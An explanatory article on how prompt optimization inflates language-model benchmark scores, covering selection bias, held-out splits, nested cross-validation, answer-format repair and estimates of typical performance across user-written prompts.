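# Best-case versus typical performance in scores from optimized prompts

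## What is measured when the prompt has been optimized

A benchmark is a fixed set of questions with known answers. Researchers use benchmarks to compare language models, such as those behind ChatGPT, and to track their progress. GSM8K, for example, consists of school arithmetic problems whose answers are single numbers. To score a model, an evaluation program combines each question with a prompt (instructions and worked examples), sends the text to the model, extracts the final answer from the reply and checks it against the answer key. The score is the share of questions the model gets right.

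A score is usually published under the model's name alone, but it reflects the combination of model, prompt and pipeline, and changing any of them can change the score. The pipeline, or harness, is the software around the model. It may give the model a calculator or a web browser, manage its memory on long tasks, allow it several attempts at a question, and apply a rule to pick the final answer.

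Prompt edits that a human reader would barely notice can change a model's score. *State of What Art?* (Mizrahi, Kaplan and colleagues, 2024) collected thousands of paraphrases of benchmark instructions and ran 20 models on them. One task was to produce a word without a given letter. Flan-T5-XL, a small open model, succeeded 19% of the time when the instruction asked for a word that "excludes" the letter and 81% of the time when it asked for a word that "lacks" it. The same edit cut the success rate of Flan-T5-large, a smaller model in the same family, from 54% to 12%.

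Those models are weak by later standards, but the problem persisted in newer ones a year later. In *Structured Prompts Improve Evaluation of Language Models*, Aali, Mohsin and colleagues (2025) tested six newer models under several prompting methods, starting from the standard prompts of HELM, a widely used benchmarking framework. On GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, Llama 3.3 70B scored 40.4% with the HELM prompt. It scored 55.8% when the researchers passed the same instruction through DSPy, a software framework that lays prompts out in a uniform structure, without adding worked examples or a request to reason step by step. GPT-4o fell from 45.5% to 41.7% under the same change, a drop small enough to be noise.

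With swings this large, anyone who reports a score has a reason to look for a good prompt first. Many people still do this by hand, but software can now run the search.

### How a prompt optimizer works

A prompt optimizer is a program that proposes prompts or whole pipelines, scores each on sample questions and keeps the best. Most of them run some version of this loop:

1. Propose a batch of candidate prompts, often by asking a language model to write them.
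2. Run each candidate on a set of questions with known answers, the tuning items, and record its score.
3. Keep the candidate, or the few candidates, with the highest scores.
4. Draft new candidates in the light of the results, and go round again until the search budget runs out.

The search budget limits how many candidate prompts, labelled examples and model calls the search may use, and how much money and time it may take. An optimized score is the score of the prompt the search produces.

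Optimizers differ mainly in what they alter at the first step. Instruction search varies the wording of the task description, while example selection varies only the worked examples. Aali and colleagues used an example-selection method that runs the model on training questions, collects the answers that scored well, assembles random sets of up to three of them, and returns the highest-scoring set after 16 trials. MIPROv2 searches over instructions and examples together. A language model drafts instructions from a summary of the dataset and the history of earlier trials, and a statistical model of the results so far guides the search towards promising combinations. In reflective rewriting methods such as GEPA, a language model reads a record of earlier attempts and revises the prompt to fix what failed.

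The tuning sets can be small. Aali and colleagues capped theirs at 100 questions per benchmark, and for MMLU-Pro, a broad test of reasoning, they had only 35 questions for choosing between prompts. They excluded the public leaderboard's questions from the search. Questions that are used only to compute the reported score, and not to choose the prompt, are called held-out items.

A search can also discard good prompts early. To find the best of roughly 175 paraphrases, Mizrahi and colleagues ran all of them on 10 questions, the top 100 on another 10, and the top 10 on the rest. This is a sensible way to save money, but it eliminated about 75 paraphrases after only 10 questions each. The best paraphrase could easily have been among them, so the prompt that wins a search is not necessarily the best one that exists.

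### Four things inside a reported score

Write S(p) for the true score of prompt p, meaning the average score the model would reach with that prompt over all items of the kind tested, with the pipeline held fixed. (If the model's answers vary from run to run, S(p) averages over the runs as well.) Nobody can observe S(p) directly, because the supply of possible questions is practically endless. What an evaluator has is an estimate from n items:

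Ŝ(p) = (s₁ + s₂ + … + sₙ) / n

Here sᵢ is 1 if the model gets item i right and 0 otherwise. For items drawn at random, the standard error of this estimate is √(S(p)(1 − S(p))/n). With a true score of 60% and 100 items, that is about 5 percentage points, so two equally good prompts will often score several points apart.

Three different quantities can then be built from S(p), and each is a reasonable thing to want to know.

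Typical performance is the mean of S(p) over a population of prompts. The population has to be stated because the same model's typical performance may differ between, for example, the prompts that software engineers write for a coding assistant and the prompts that schoolchildren write for homework.

Motivated-user performance is the expected value of S(p̂), where p̂ is the prompt that a person with stated skill, data, time and money ends up with after trying to get a good result. It is an expected value because p̂ depends partly on chance, so two users with the same budget, or one user with a different handful of tuning items, would settle on different prompts.

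Best-case performance is the maximum of S(p) over all allowed prompts, or over all allowed pipelines if the search covers those too. This maximum depends on what the rules allow, so it is different when they permit web search and a thousand attempts per question than when they permit only one plain instruction.

Mizrahi and colleagues defined measures similar to the first and last of these, the average and the maximum score over a set of paraphrases. They recommend the average to developers who want to show that a new model handles varied phrasing, and the maximum to someone building a single application around one fixed prompt, who can search for a good one. The two scores can differ greatly. On a task about rhyming words, Falcon-Instruct 7B scored 0.74 with its best paraphrase but averaged 0.17 over all of them.

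Their maximum is a maximum of observed scores, however, and this lets in a fourth ingredient. A prompt wins a search partly because it is good and partly because the tuning items happened to suit it. Selection bias is the amount by which the winner's score on the tuning items exceeds its true score for that second reason, or Ŝ(p̂) − S(p̂). The direction of the bias follows from a short argument. Take a fixed list of candidates and suppose that each Ŝ(p) is correct on average. The average of the highest observed score is then at least as large as the highest true score on the list:

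E[max Ŝ(p)] ≥ max S(p) ≥ S(p̂)

Averaged over many repetitions, the winning score is at least as high as the true score of the best candidate, which is at least as high as the true score of the candidate that won. The size of the excess depends on the numbers of candidates and tuning items, among other things. As a remedy, Mizrahi and colleagues advise checking the chosen prompt on a new sample.

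In a made-up example, someone tries five prompts on the same tuning items, picks the one that scores highest, and runs it again on held-out items.

| Prompt | Score on tuning items (%) | Score on held-out items (%) |
|---|---|---|
| A | 52 | not run |
| B | 58 | not run |
| C | 60 | not run |
| D | 61 | not run |
| E | 71 | 66 |

The mean of the five tuning scores is 60.4, roughly what a person would get by picking one of these prompts without testing any. The mean counts every prompt, so it involves no selection, and it estimates typical performance if the five are a fair sample of what people write.

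Prompt E scored 71 on the questions the tester used to pick it, so that score is probably too high as a forecast for new questions. Its score of 66 on the held-out questions is a fairer forecast because the tester did not use them to pick it. The five-point drop is an estimate of the selection bias, but a noisy one, because the held-out questions are also a sample.

The 66 is also evidence of what a motivated user would get if they did nothing more than try five prompts. But it comes from a single search, and estimating the expected value would require repeating the entire search several times with fresh candidates and fresh tuning items. The table doesn't show the best case, since a sixth prompt might have done better than any of these. A developer could report the model's score as 71 and a critic could report it as 60, and both would be quoting the same experiment correctly.

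### What a person can do and what a person will do

Psychologists faced the same ambiguity in testing people long before language models existed. In 1949 Lee Cronbach divided tests into those of maximum and those of typical performance, and *Predicting Typical and Maximum Performance with Measures of Motivation and Abilities* (Klehe and Latham, 2008) starts from this division. An ability test measures maximum performance, because the candidate tries to earn the best score possible. Tests of typical performance investigate, in Cronbach's words, "not what the person can do but what he does".

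Paul Sackett, Sheldon Zedeck and Lawrence Fogli extended the distinction from tests to job performance in a 1988 study of supermarket cashiers. They defined maximum performance as what workers do when they know they are being evaluated, accept an instruction to do their best, and have to sustain the effort only briefly. Typical performance is the average over a long period in which workers are hardly aware of being evaluated and nobody has asked for special effort. Cascio and Aguinis (2001), in *The Federal Uniform Guidelines on Employee Selection Procedures (1978)*, report the study's main result, that measures of what the employees could do correlated only slightly with measures of what they did from day to day.

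When best-case and typical performance are weakly correlated, a ranking by one is a poor guide to a ranking by the other. The cashier who is fastest in front of the supervisor may be only average over an ordinary month, and a steadier colleague may be faster over that period. *Ability Tests Measure Personality, Personality Tests Measure Ability* gives the example of person A, who is more talkative than person B on most days, though B may be able to be more talkative than A ever is, given a strong enough reason. Which of them is more outgoing depends on which measure is used.

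It is less clear how weak the link is in general. Klehe and Latham quote Sackett as saying in 2007 that relatively little research had directly examined the size of the relationship. A fair comparison has to measure both kinds of performance in the same way, at the same time and with equal reliability, which field studies seldom do. The slight correlation among the cashiers is good evidence that best-case and typical performance can be weakly related, but weaker evidence of how closely they are usually related.

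The motivational explanation has better support. Almost everyone tries hard when observed, so the remaining differences in performance mostly reflect ability. Klehe and Anderson (2007), in *Working Hard and Working Smart*, tested this with 138 people who spent an hour and a half looking up prices on two retailers' websites, a dull task that eight others had abandoned. People tried harder in the maximum condition, where differences in effort predicted performance less well, and differences in knowledge and skill predicted it better, than in the typical condition. Klehe and Latham found a matching pattern when they had 167 business students rate one another's teamwork. Ability predicted both maximum and typical performance, but motivation predicted only typical performance.

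The analogy with language models is imperfect because a cashier supplies her own effort, while the effort that separates a model's typical score from its best comes from whoever writes the prompt and builds the pipeline. The cashier's typical performance is therefore an average over her working days, but a model has no typical performance until someone specifies a population of prompts. The psychologists' warning that maximum and typical performance are ends of a continuum still carries over fairly directly. A search over five prompts sits nearer the typical end than a search over five thousand, so an optimized score is hard to place on that continuum unless its search budget is reported.

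Klehe and Latham also criticize several studies for treating a worker's highest recorded performance under typical conditions as their maximum performance. Most people who report optimized scores follow a similar procedure. A cashier's fastest day of the year reflects some skill, but also short queues and customers with little produce to weigh.

Cascio and Aguinis point out that employers test applicants under conditions that bring out their maximum performance, but supervisors later judge the people hired on their typical performance. They think this mismatch may partly explain why it has been so hard for employers to account for more than about a quarter of the variation in job performance with selection procedures.

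## Testing whether the gain is real or an artifact of the search

In the made-up search over five prompts, the winning prompt scored 71 on the tuning items and 66 on the held-out ones. Nobody can predict the gap in a single search, but simple arithmetic gives its average size, which depends mainly on how many prompts the search tries and how many items it scores them on.

### How much luck adds to the winning score

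Suppose an optimizer tries 50 prompts that are all equally good, each with a true accuracy of 60%, and scores each one on its own random draw of 100 items. Each score then has a standard error of 4.9 percentage points. About two thirds of the scores will land between 55 and 65, and a few will stray further. The optimizer keeps the highest. Among 50 independent draws from a normal distribution, which is a good approximation here, the highest lies on average 2.25 standard errors above the mean. The expected winning score is therefore

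60 + 2.25 × 4.9 ≈ 71

A developer who started with one of these prompts and switched to the winner would report a gain of about 11 points, but users would see no improvement.

The same calculation works for other searches. The table gives the expected excess, in percentage points, when every prompt has a true accuracy of 60%.

| Prompts tried | 25 items each | 100 items each | 400 items each |
|---|---|---|---|
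| 5 | 11.4 | 5.7 | 2.8 |
| 50 | 22.0 | 11.0 | 5.5 |
| 500 | 29.8 | 14.9 | 7.4 |

The excess grows slowly as the search gets longer. Going from 50 prompts to 500 increases it by about a third, while cutting the tuning items from 100 to 25 doubles it. A small tuning set is therefore usually a bigger problem than a long search.

These figures are too pessimistic for most real optimizers, which score all their candidates on the same items. If the sample happens to contain many easy questions, every prompt benefits, and this shared luck can't help one prompt beat another. Write ρ for the correlation between the errors of any two prompts, and σ for the standard error. Each prompt's error then splits into a shared part and a part of its own:

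error = σ × (√ρ × shared luck + √(1 − ρ) × own luck)

Only the luck specific to each prompt affects which prompt wins, so the expected excess is multiplied by √(1 − ρ). With a correlation ρ of 0.5, the 11 points in the example become 7.8, and with a correlation of 0.8 they become 4.9. The shared luck still changes the reported score, but it is as likely to lower it as to raise it.

In practice, some prompts are better than others. If the 50 true accuracies vary around 60% with a standard deviation of 3 points, and each prompt is again scored on a separate draw of 100 items, true differences and sampling error together give the observed scores a standard deviation of √(3² + 4.9²), or about 5.7 points. The winner's expected score is then 60 + 2.25 × 5.7, or about 73%. But true differences account for only 3²/(3² + 4.9²), or about 9/33, of the variance in observed scores, so on average only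 that share of the winner's 13-point lead over the mean reflects higher true accuracy. Its expected true accuracy is about 63.5%.

This search found a prompt about 3.5 points better than average, but it fell short of the best of the 50, whose expected true accuracy is nearly 67%. Noise in the tuning scores inflates the winner's score and also makes the search pick a worse winner. If the optimizer scores all 50 prompts on the same items and their errors have a correlation of 0.5, the winner's tuning score is about 70% and its true accuracy is about 64.4%.

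Machine-learning researchers described this problem well before anyone optimized prompts. People choosing between models or settings often want a selection score that is right on average. Cawley and Talbot's *On Over-fitting in Model Selection and Subsequent Selection Bias in Performance Evaluation* (2010) showed that low variance matters at least as much, because a noisy score lets the selection step fit the noise. Their argument applies to any choice made by maximizing a score on a finite sample, including a prompt search. In 2021, Ethan Perez, Douwe Kiela and Kyunghyun Cho made a related criticism of language-model research. They noted that researchers reporting how well models learned from a handful of examples had often used many more labelled examples to choose the prompt.

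### Gaps in recent optimizer studies

*Reflective Prompt Optimization of a Deep-Research Agent* (Lumer, Sen and colleagues, 2026) applied the reflective rewriting method GEPA to a system that searches a collection of news articles and writes reports with citations. Language-model judges gave each report a reward between 0 and 1, based on whether the answer was correct and the sources supported the claims. GEPA produced six rewritten versions of the prompts and selected the one that scored best on 24 tasks. That version beat the original by 0.202 on those tasks and by 0.079 on 500 held-out tasks about other topics.

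The paper attributes the gap to selection from a small sample with a noisy judge, but that is probably only part of the explanation. Based on its figures, the standard error for the difference between two prompts on 24 tasks is about 0.065. At that noise level, picking the highest-scoring of six equally good rewrites would inflate the chosen prompt's score by roughly 0.06. The 24 tasks may also have happened to suit the rewritten prompts in general, which is ordinary sampling error.

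Memorization was another possible cause of the gap. GEPA reads training questions together with their answers, and nearly half of the winning prompt, by word count, was a list of them. But memorization is unlikely to explain the gap, because the 24 tasks used to choose the prompt shared no topic with the training questions. Lumer and colleagues also tested the winning prompt on the 24 training questions themselves, where it beat the original by only 0.090, about as much as on new topics.

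Mitra and Mahmud (2026) found smaller gaps on average in *Beyond Aggregate Accuracy*. They had GPT-5 rewrite prompts for two smaller models, for up to three rounds, on five benchmarks. Over the 17 runs that ended with an edited prompt, the mean gain was 7.9 points on the tuning items and 5.2 on held-out items. In eight of those runs, the program returned the last prompt it had written, regardless of its score, which may have kept the average gap down. The table compares some of their runs with the three by Lumer and colleagues, with rewards multiplied by 100.

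| Study | Task | Tuning items | Held-out items | Gain on tuning items | Gain on held-out items |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lumer and colleagues | Cited reports, run 1 | 24 | 500 | 20.2 | 7.9 |
| Lumer and colleagues | Cited reports, run 2 | 24 | 500 | 29.0 | 13.0 |
| Lumer and colleagues | Cited reports, run 3 | 24 | 500 | 14.7 | 11.2 |
| Mitra and Mahmud | Hearsay law | 25 | 49 | 20.0 | 2.0 |
| Mitra and Mahmud | Obeying output rules | 14 | 42 | 14.3 | 23.8 |
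| Mitra and Mahmud | Removing private details | 30 | 38 | 23.3 | 26.3 |
| Mitra and Mahmud | Competition mathematics | 32 | 30 | 6.2 | −3.3 |

The four runs by Mitra and Mahmud all used GPT-4.1 Mini. In two rows, the held-out gain is the larger of the two gains. Selection bias is an average effect over many searches, so it need not appear in each one, especially when there are few items. On 14 items, a gain of 14.3 points is two more correct answers.

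Small tuning sets can also hide a real difference. In *More Debate, Same Evidence* (2026), two optimized prompts tied on 24 development items, with 16 correct answers each, and then differed by 8.3 points on 120 held-out items. The standard error of a score on 24 items is nearly 10 points, so the tie was almost no evidence that the prompts were equally good.

*How Should a Prompt Optimizer Spend a Tight Budget?* (2026) compared prompts' tuning scores, which had guided an optimizer's choices, with their scores on unseen questions. Across 34 combinations of subject and benchmark, the median correlation was only 0.20. The comparison covered mainly the 12 highest-scoring prompts in each search, which would weaken the correlation because their tuning scores were already similar. The search produced a real but small gain, with its chosen prompt beating the average candidate by a median of 1.7 points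 on unseen questions.

### Keeping some items out of the search

The standard remedy is to divide the items before the search begins. In July 2026 the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science's *Best Practice* set out such a division for outside evaluators. The Network, whose members include the United Kingdom, the United States, Japan and the European Union, was formerly the International Network of AI Safety Institutes. It suggests three sets with no items in common:

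- an exploratory set of perhaps 2–5 items, for trying things by hand and reading the model's replies;
- a tuning set, typically 70–80% of the items, for choosing prompts and settings;
- an evaluation set, typically 20–30% of the items, for the final score only.

The guidance describes tuning on the items used for the final score as one of the "most common and consequential mistakes" in elicitation. It also calls for evaluators to record every setting they tried and discarded. That record matters for the arithmetic above because readers can't estimate how much of a tuning score is due to luck unless they know how many prompts the search tried.

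Scoring the prompt on held-out questions corrects a score that is too high on average, but the new score can be very imprecise. On a benchmark of 200 questions, a 20% share leaves 40 held-out items. At a true accuracy of 60%, the standard error is then 7.7 points, and a 95% interval extends about 15 points either way.

According to a footnote to the guidance, the percentages are a rule of thumb, and the absolute size of the sets is what usually matters. Recent optimizer studies have generally held out a larger share. Lumer and colleagues kept 500 of 548 tasks for the final test. *HALLMARK* (2026), a benchmark for programs that check citations, used 200 items to optimize a prompt and 831 to report the result. Extra tuning items are worth having when the aim is to deploy the best prompt, but an evaluator who wants to publish a precise score should put more items in the held-out set.

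Running the original prompt on the same held-out items provides more information from a small set. Only the questions that one prompt gets right and the other gets wrong help show which prompt is better. In the hearsay run in the table, the new prompt fixed seven held-out answers and broke six, which gives no reason to prefer it. In the run on obeying output rules, it fixed twelve and broke two. If the rewrite had made no difference, each changed answer would have been equally likely to go either way, and a split at least that uneven would occur only about 1.3% of the time, so the result is fairly strong evidence of a gain even with only 42 questions.

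#### Nested cross-validation

When every item is precious, an evaluator can let each one serve both purposes at different times. Take the 200 questions again and divide them into five parts of 40. Then:

1. Set one part aside.
2. Run the entire optimizer on the other 160 questions, including whatever division it makes between items for drafting prompts and items for choosing among them.
3. Score the winning prompt on the 40 questions set aside.
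4. Repeat for the other four parts and average the five scores.

This is nested cross-validation, in which every question counts once toward the final score and has no influence on the prompt it tests. The standard error falls to about 3.5 points, or somewhat more because the five searches share most of their tuning questions.

The whole prompt search has to take place inside the cross-validation loop. If a prompt is optimized on all 200 questions and only then cross-validated, every question has already influenced which prompt was chosen. The textbook chapter *Overfitting to Predictors and External Validation* makes the same objection to choosing a statistical model's input variables before resampling, because resampling then doesn't capture how the selection step varies and so cannot measure its effect.

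Nested cross-validation requires five searches instead of one. It also produces five different prompts, so the average measures how well the optimizer's prompts tend to perform when it tunes on 160 questions, not the quality of any particular prompt. A developer who needs one prompt to deploy can run the optimizer a final time on all 200 questions and use the average as a forecast of that prompt's performance.

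### Repeating the search

A held-out score can be accurate for one prompt and still be a poor guide to the optimizer's typical gain, since a second run usually ends with a different prompt. In the first run by Lumer and colleagues, the held-out gain was 0.079, with a 95% interval from 0.051 to 0.107. The other two runs gained 0.130 and 0.112, both above that interval. The interval accounts for the choice of test questions but not for randomness in the search, so it was too narrow to predict the next run's gain.

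Zehle, Schlager and colleagues (2025), in *CAPO*, compared their optimizer, CAPO, with three others, running each three times per model and dataset. On GSM8K with Qwen2.5-32B, EvoPromptGA, one of the three, averaged 61.3% and CAPO 60.2%. But the standard deviation across runs was 8.4 points for EvoPromptGA and 4.8 for CAPO, so these runs can't show which is better. Sampling error with 500 test questions would be only about 2 points, and all the runs used the same questions, so most of the variation must have come from the searches finding prompts of quite different quality.

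It is sensible to report the average held-out score over several complete searches and how much the scores varied. Reporting the run with the best held-out score instead would reintroduce selection bias, this time on the held-out items.

Even a fixed prompt can give different results from one run to the next. Mitra and Mahmud ran one prompt twice on 30 competition mathematics problems, with the model's randomness setting at zero. The model got four right the first time and three the second.

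Differences between runs of the same prompt can be large enough to hide differences between prompts. In *How Prompt Style Affects AI Accuracy and Speed in Competitive Programming*, Alarifi and Alam (2026) had GPT-5.5 write programs for five tasks from prompts in nine styles, such as a formal specification, a checklist or a lesson for a beginner. Each style had one prompt per task, and they ran every prompt nine times.

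One task asked for a program to find the size of the largest group of mutually connected points in a network. The score depended on how large a network the program could handle within one second per test. The prompt written as a formal specification had the highest average score, 72, and the one written as a beginner's lesson had the lowest, 57. But every style had at least one run that scored below 40 and at least one above 83, and a rank-based test gave p = 0.97. If style had no effect, differences at least as large as these would turn up about 97% of the time. An optimizer that ran each prompt once and kept the one with the highest score would have been choosing almost at random.

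The result doesn't generalize to every task. On a puzzle from the International Olympiad in Informatics, in which prisoners pass on information by writing a number on a whiteboard, a prompt that framed the task as a contest against other AI systems averaged 79, while the beginner's lesson averaged 58. The effect of style on this puzzle remained significant after correction for testing five tasks, though only just (p = 0.048). The value of 0.97 also doesn't prove that style made no difference to the speed of the network programs, since nine runs per prompt are enough to detect only fairly large effects. The study used no optimizer, and another prompt in the same style might have done better or worse. The lesson for prompt searches is to measure how much one prompt's score varies from run to run before ranking several.

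### What a held-out score can still get wrong

Held-out items protect less against selection bias each time a team reuses them. Suppose the team optimizes a prompt, checks it on 100 held-out items, is disappointed and tries again. If it tests ten equally good prompts this way and reports the best result, the reported score will be too high by about 7.5 points on average if the errors are independent, or about 5 points if their correlation is 0.5. This bias arises even if the team never formally tuned on the held-out items, because it used them to choose a prompt.

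Letting the optimizer read the held-out questions inflates the score far more. Mitra and Mahmud tested this on hearsay questions. Without access to the 64 test items, the optimizer raised accuracy from 68.8% to 73.4%, but when they gave it those items as feedback, accuracy reached 95.3%. *HALLMARK* warns that "prompt optimizers leak by default", so evaluators have to check which files the software can read.

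Running four optimizers and reporting only the best held-out score also biases that score upwards, even if none of the searches used the held-out items. The same applies to choosing the best prompting method for each model after seeing the results, as Aali and colleagues did in their study of DSPy prompts. The bias is smaller than in a search over 50 prompts because there are fewer candidates, but it can easily exceed a gap of a point or two between leading methods.

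Testing on held-out questions also doesn't reveal faults in the grader, because the same grader marks both sets. If a judge rewards confident phrasing, an optimizer can find prompts that produce it, and the gain will persist on new questions. Lumer and colleagues therefore had one author check a sample of citations. The main judge agreed with him on 80% of its verdicts about whether a source supported a claim, and was too generous in seven of the nine disagreements. They also re-scored 12 held-out tasks with a judge from a different company and still found a gain (0.129, against 0.069 from the original judges). Twelve tasks are too few to settle the size of the gain, but the result is evidence against the gain coming only from prompts tailored to one judge.

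Leaked questions are harder to deal with, because a model may have seen the questions and answers in both halves of a split benchmark during training. Zehle and colleagues acknowledge that all five of their datasets are older than the models they tested, but argue, reasonably, that this affects all the optimizers equally and leaves the comparison between them intact. Their argument is less reassuring when the scores are used to measure what the models can do on new problems.

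Finally, the held-out items may differ from the ones that matter in use. A random split makes the tuning and held-out items similar, which can inflate the optimized prompt's score. *TextReg* (2026) describes optimized prompts that still work on new questions from the same source but do worse on harder or slightly different tasks, often because they have accumulated many narrow instructions. Splitting by topic, as Lumer and colleagues did, is a stricter test. Their winning prompt gained 0.112 on new questions about the training topics and 0.079 on new topics. But all their articles came from one collection of news, so the result is weak evidence of how the prompt would perform for a user who wants cited reports on medical research.

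### Gains from repaired answer formats

A gain can pass all these tests and still come mostly from fixing a measurement error. An automatic grader usually looks for the answer in a set place, such as a final line beginning with "Answer". If the model solves the problem but writes its answer elsewhere, the grader marks it wrong. An optimizer that adds a clearer instruction about the final line will raise the score on any set of items, even though the model is no better at the task.

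The starting instructions can change the result greatly. Zehle and colleagues ran EvoPromptGA on AG News, where the model sorts news stories by topic. It reached 88.7% when it started from instructions written for the task, but with generic instructions it stayed at 23.2% throughout the search because the model never produced a valid topic label. CAPO also started from generic instructions and reached 89.3%, but it supplies a description of the task when it drafts new prompts. Someone who reported only the CAPO search could claim a gain of some 60 points, though most of it probably came from telling the model which labels to use.

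An evaluator can separate gains due to better formatting from gains due to better answers by counting the replies that the grader could read. Accuracy is the share of replies that are readable multiplied by the share of readable replies that are correct. Suppose the original prompt gives 80% readable replies, of which 75% are correct, for a score of 60%. The optimized prompt gives 98% readable replies, of which 76.5% are correct, for a score of 75%. If only the format had improved, the score would have risen to 98% × 75%, or 73.5%. So 13.5 of the 15 points come from better formatting and 1.5 from better answers.

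This calculation assumes that the unreadable replies would have been right as often as the others. That may be false, because models often fail to reach the final line when the problem is hard and they run out of space. It is safer to re-mark the unreadable replies by hand, or with a grader that accepts an answer anywhere in the text.

Fixing the format before the search starts is better still. The UK AI Security Institute's *A structured protocol for elicitation experiments* has a checklist that includes finding and correcting egregious failures, and the handful of exploratory items in the Network's scheme is enough to reveal many of them. Evaluators should make the same repair to the original prompt, because otherwise the measured gain will include the effect of the repair. Mitra and Mahmud told their optimizer not to change the format of the answer line, so format repair is a less likely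 explanation for their gains.

Whether a format failure should count against a model depends on what the score is for. If the score is meant to measure mathematical ability, a correct answer in the wrong place should count as correct, but a company whose software automatically reads the final line should count it as a failure because customers will notice the error.

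## Estimating typical performance across the prompts people write

Most people who use a language model have never run a prompt search. They type a request in their own words, so the score of a carefully selected prompt may be a poor forecast of the results they will get, even if the developer measured it on held-out items. Typical performance, whether taken as a mean or a median over their prompts, is a better forecast for them. Estimating it takes four steps:

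1. State whose prompts count, and for which task.
2. Collect or generate a sample of prompts from that population, without discarding the ones that work badly.
3. Score the model with each prompt, using the same pipeline and the same grader throughout.
4. Report how the scores are distributed, how many prompts there were and where they came from.

The first step is easy to skip because software can average any set of prompts. *What Single-Prompt Accuracy Misses* (2026), an audit of model reliability, uses five variants of each prompt. For reasoning questions, one gives a plain instruction, another rewords it and moves it before the question, a third has no instruction, a fourth adds three worked examples, and a fifth asks the model to think step by step. Comparing the five is informative, but their average would not represent any particular group of users, since casual users rarely supply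 worked examples and a company building a product might always do so.

### Where the prompts come from

Machine paraphrases are the easiest source of alternative prompts. Mizrahi and colleagues had GPT-3.5-Turbo rewrite benchmark instructions by three methods, and people checked the results. About 90% of the rewrites were correct for LMENTRY, a set of simple word tasks, and about 84% for BIG-Bench Hard, a set of harder reasoning problems. Removing the incorrect rewrites hardly changed the models' ranking by average score, so an evaluator who only wants a ranking can probably skip the check.

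Other researchers screen much more strictly. *When Protection Overrides Consequences* (2026) studies which of two problems a model attends to first. The researchers told Gemini 3.8 Flash to rewrite 285 prompts but keep every number, every physical detail and the order of the options. They dropped a rewrite if either of two judges objected to it, which left 262, and found no change of meaning in the 50 they read themselves. The rewording produced no statistically reliable shift in behaviour in the four models they tested. Strict screening suits a test of whether wording alone matters, but it makes the sample less like what people write. Real requests leave out facts and contain mistakes, so a strict judge would reject many of them.

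Format variation keeps most of the words and changes the punctuation, line breaks or answer labels. *Efficient multi-prompt evaluation of LLMs* (Polo, Xu and colleagues, 2024) used it to make 100 versions of the prompt for MMLU, a multiple-choice test covering 57 subjects. The paper also cites a 2023 study by Sclar and colleagues, in which small format changes shifted some models' accuracy by as much as 76 points. These variations are reasonably representative of the prompts that developers' programs assemble from fixed templates, but they poorly represent what people type into a chat window, where they seldom label their questions or separate them with dashes.

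Logged user prompts, where a company has permission to use them, are closest to what people write. They include typos, missing context and requests that make sense only to the person who wrote them. But a log has no answer key, so somebody has to grade the replies. Users also ask different questions, so a low score may reflect hard questions rather than poor wording. Logs also omit people who gave up on the product or have not tried it.

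An evaluator can avoid the grading and difficulty problems by recruiting people from the target group, showing them benchmark tasks and asking them to write the instructions. This costs more than running a paraphrasing script, but it produces human-written prompts for questions with known answers.

The choice of source matters because a larger sample can't correct a bad one. Jo and Wilson (2026), in *Position*, a paper arguing that evaluations need an explicit theory of capability, set this out formally. Let θ be the model's average score on a question over all the ways people would naturally phrase it. Let δ be the average amount by which a set of generated rewordings raises or lowers that score. As the number of rewordings grows, the mean score over them approaches

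θ + δ

More rewordings make the estimate more precise but don't change δ. A mean score over paraphrases by GPT-3.5-Turbo is typical only of scores on that model's paraphrases. Jo and Wilson call the true distribution of phrasings "fundamentally unknowable". That seems too strong for a company with a year of logs, though it is fair for a public benchmark meant to represent everyone.

The average score across paraphrases could also depend on which types of change the paraphrase generator makes most often. *Language Modeling and Understanding Through Paraphrase Generation and Detection* (2026) sorted changes to prompts by linguistic type, such as vocabulary, syntax and word form, and tested them with five models on 120 tasks. Certain types of change produced significant gains in many models.

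### The average, the maximum and a score that combines them

Mizrahi and colleagues tested 20 models on 39 tasks from three benchmarks, using about 6.5 million test instances. Nearly all of the work was on 16 open models. The other four were OpenAI models, which they tested on fewer tasks because of the cost.

The paraphrases changed the models' ranking as well as their scores. On one BIG-Bench Hard task, the model T0pp came first with one instruction and ninth with another. On 15 of 25 tasks, the researchers found two paraphrases that ranked more pairs of models in opposite orders than in the same order. That finding is weaker than it sounds, because 240 paraphrases form more than 28,000 pairs. With only 100 questions per paraphrase, some pairs of paraphrases would disagree badly by chance, especially about models of similar ability.

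Besides the average and the maximum over a set of paraphrases, they propose two measures that combine them, with scores running from 0 to 1:

- saturation = 1 − (maximum − average)
- combined score = saturation × maximum

Saturation is high when the average prompt does nearly as well as the best one. The researchers suggest using the combined score to choose a model for a platform with many uses, such as a general chatbot, where both peak performance and robustness matter. The following table applies the measures to three imaginary models.

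| Model | Maximum | Average | Saturation | Combined score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| X | 0.80 | 0.60 | 0.80 | 0.64 |
| Y | 0.72 | 0.70 | 0.98 | 0.71 |
| Z | 0.90 | 0.60 | 0.70 | 0.63 |

X has a higher maximum score than Y but a lower combined score. A company with time to search for a good prompt should prefer X, but Y is the better choice if customers write their own instructions.

The combined score has a flaw, as Z shows. Z has the same average as X and a higher maximum, yet its combined score is lower. If the average stays fixed at A, then once the maximum passes (1 + A)/2, raising it further lowers the combined score. Publishing the average and the maximum separately is more informative.

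Selection bias also inflates the maximum score. If 240 paraphrases all had a true accuracy of 60%, and their errors on the same 100 questions had a correlation of 0.5, the best observed score would be nearly 10 points too high on average.

A score from a benchmark's original instruction alone can overstate typical performance across paraphrases. In the smaller test of OpenAI models, the original instruction scored higher than the estimated average over paraphrases in 72.5% of cases. For davinci, the oldest of the four models, the original instructions scored 21 points higher on average. The original instructions may have been clearer than the model-written paraphrases, or the models may have seen the originals in training.

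### How many prompts and how many questions

An estimate of typical performance rests on a sample of prompts and a sample of questions, and both contribute error. Suppose an evaluator uses m prompts and n questions and collects N answers in total. If the design is balanced, the variance of the average score is roughly

σ²(prompts)/m + σ²(questions)/n + σ²(remainder)/N

The first variance measures how much the prompts' true scores differ, and the second measures how much the questions differ in difficulty. The remaining variance has other sources, including prompts that suit some questions better than others.

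The table assumes a model with a typical accuracy of 60% and prompts whose true scores have a standard deviation of 5 points. A right-or-wrong answer at 60% accuracy has a variance of 0.24, which the table assumes is made up of 0.0025 from prompts, 0.15 from questions and 0.0875 from the remainder.

| Design | Model calls | Standard error (points) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 prompt on 200 questions | 200 | 6.1 |
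| 20 prompts, each on 10 different questions | 200 | 3.6 |
| 20 prompts, each on all 200 questions | 4,000 | 3.0 |

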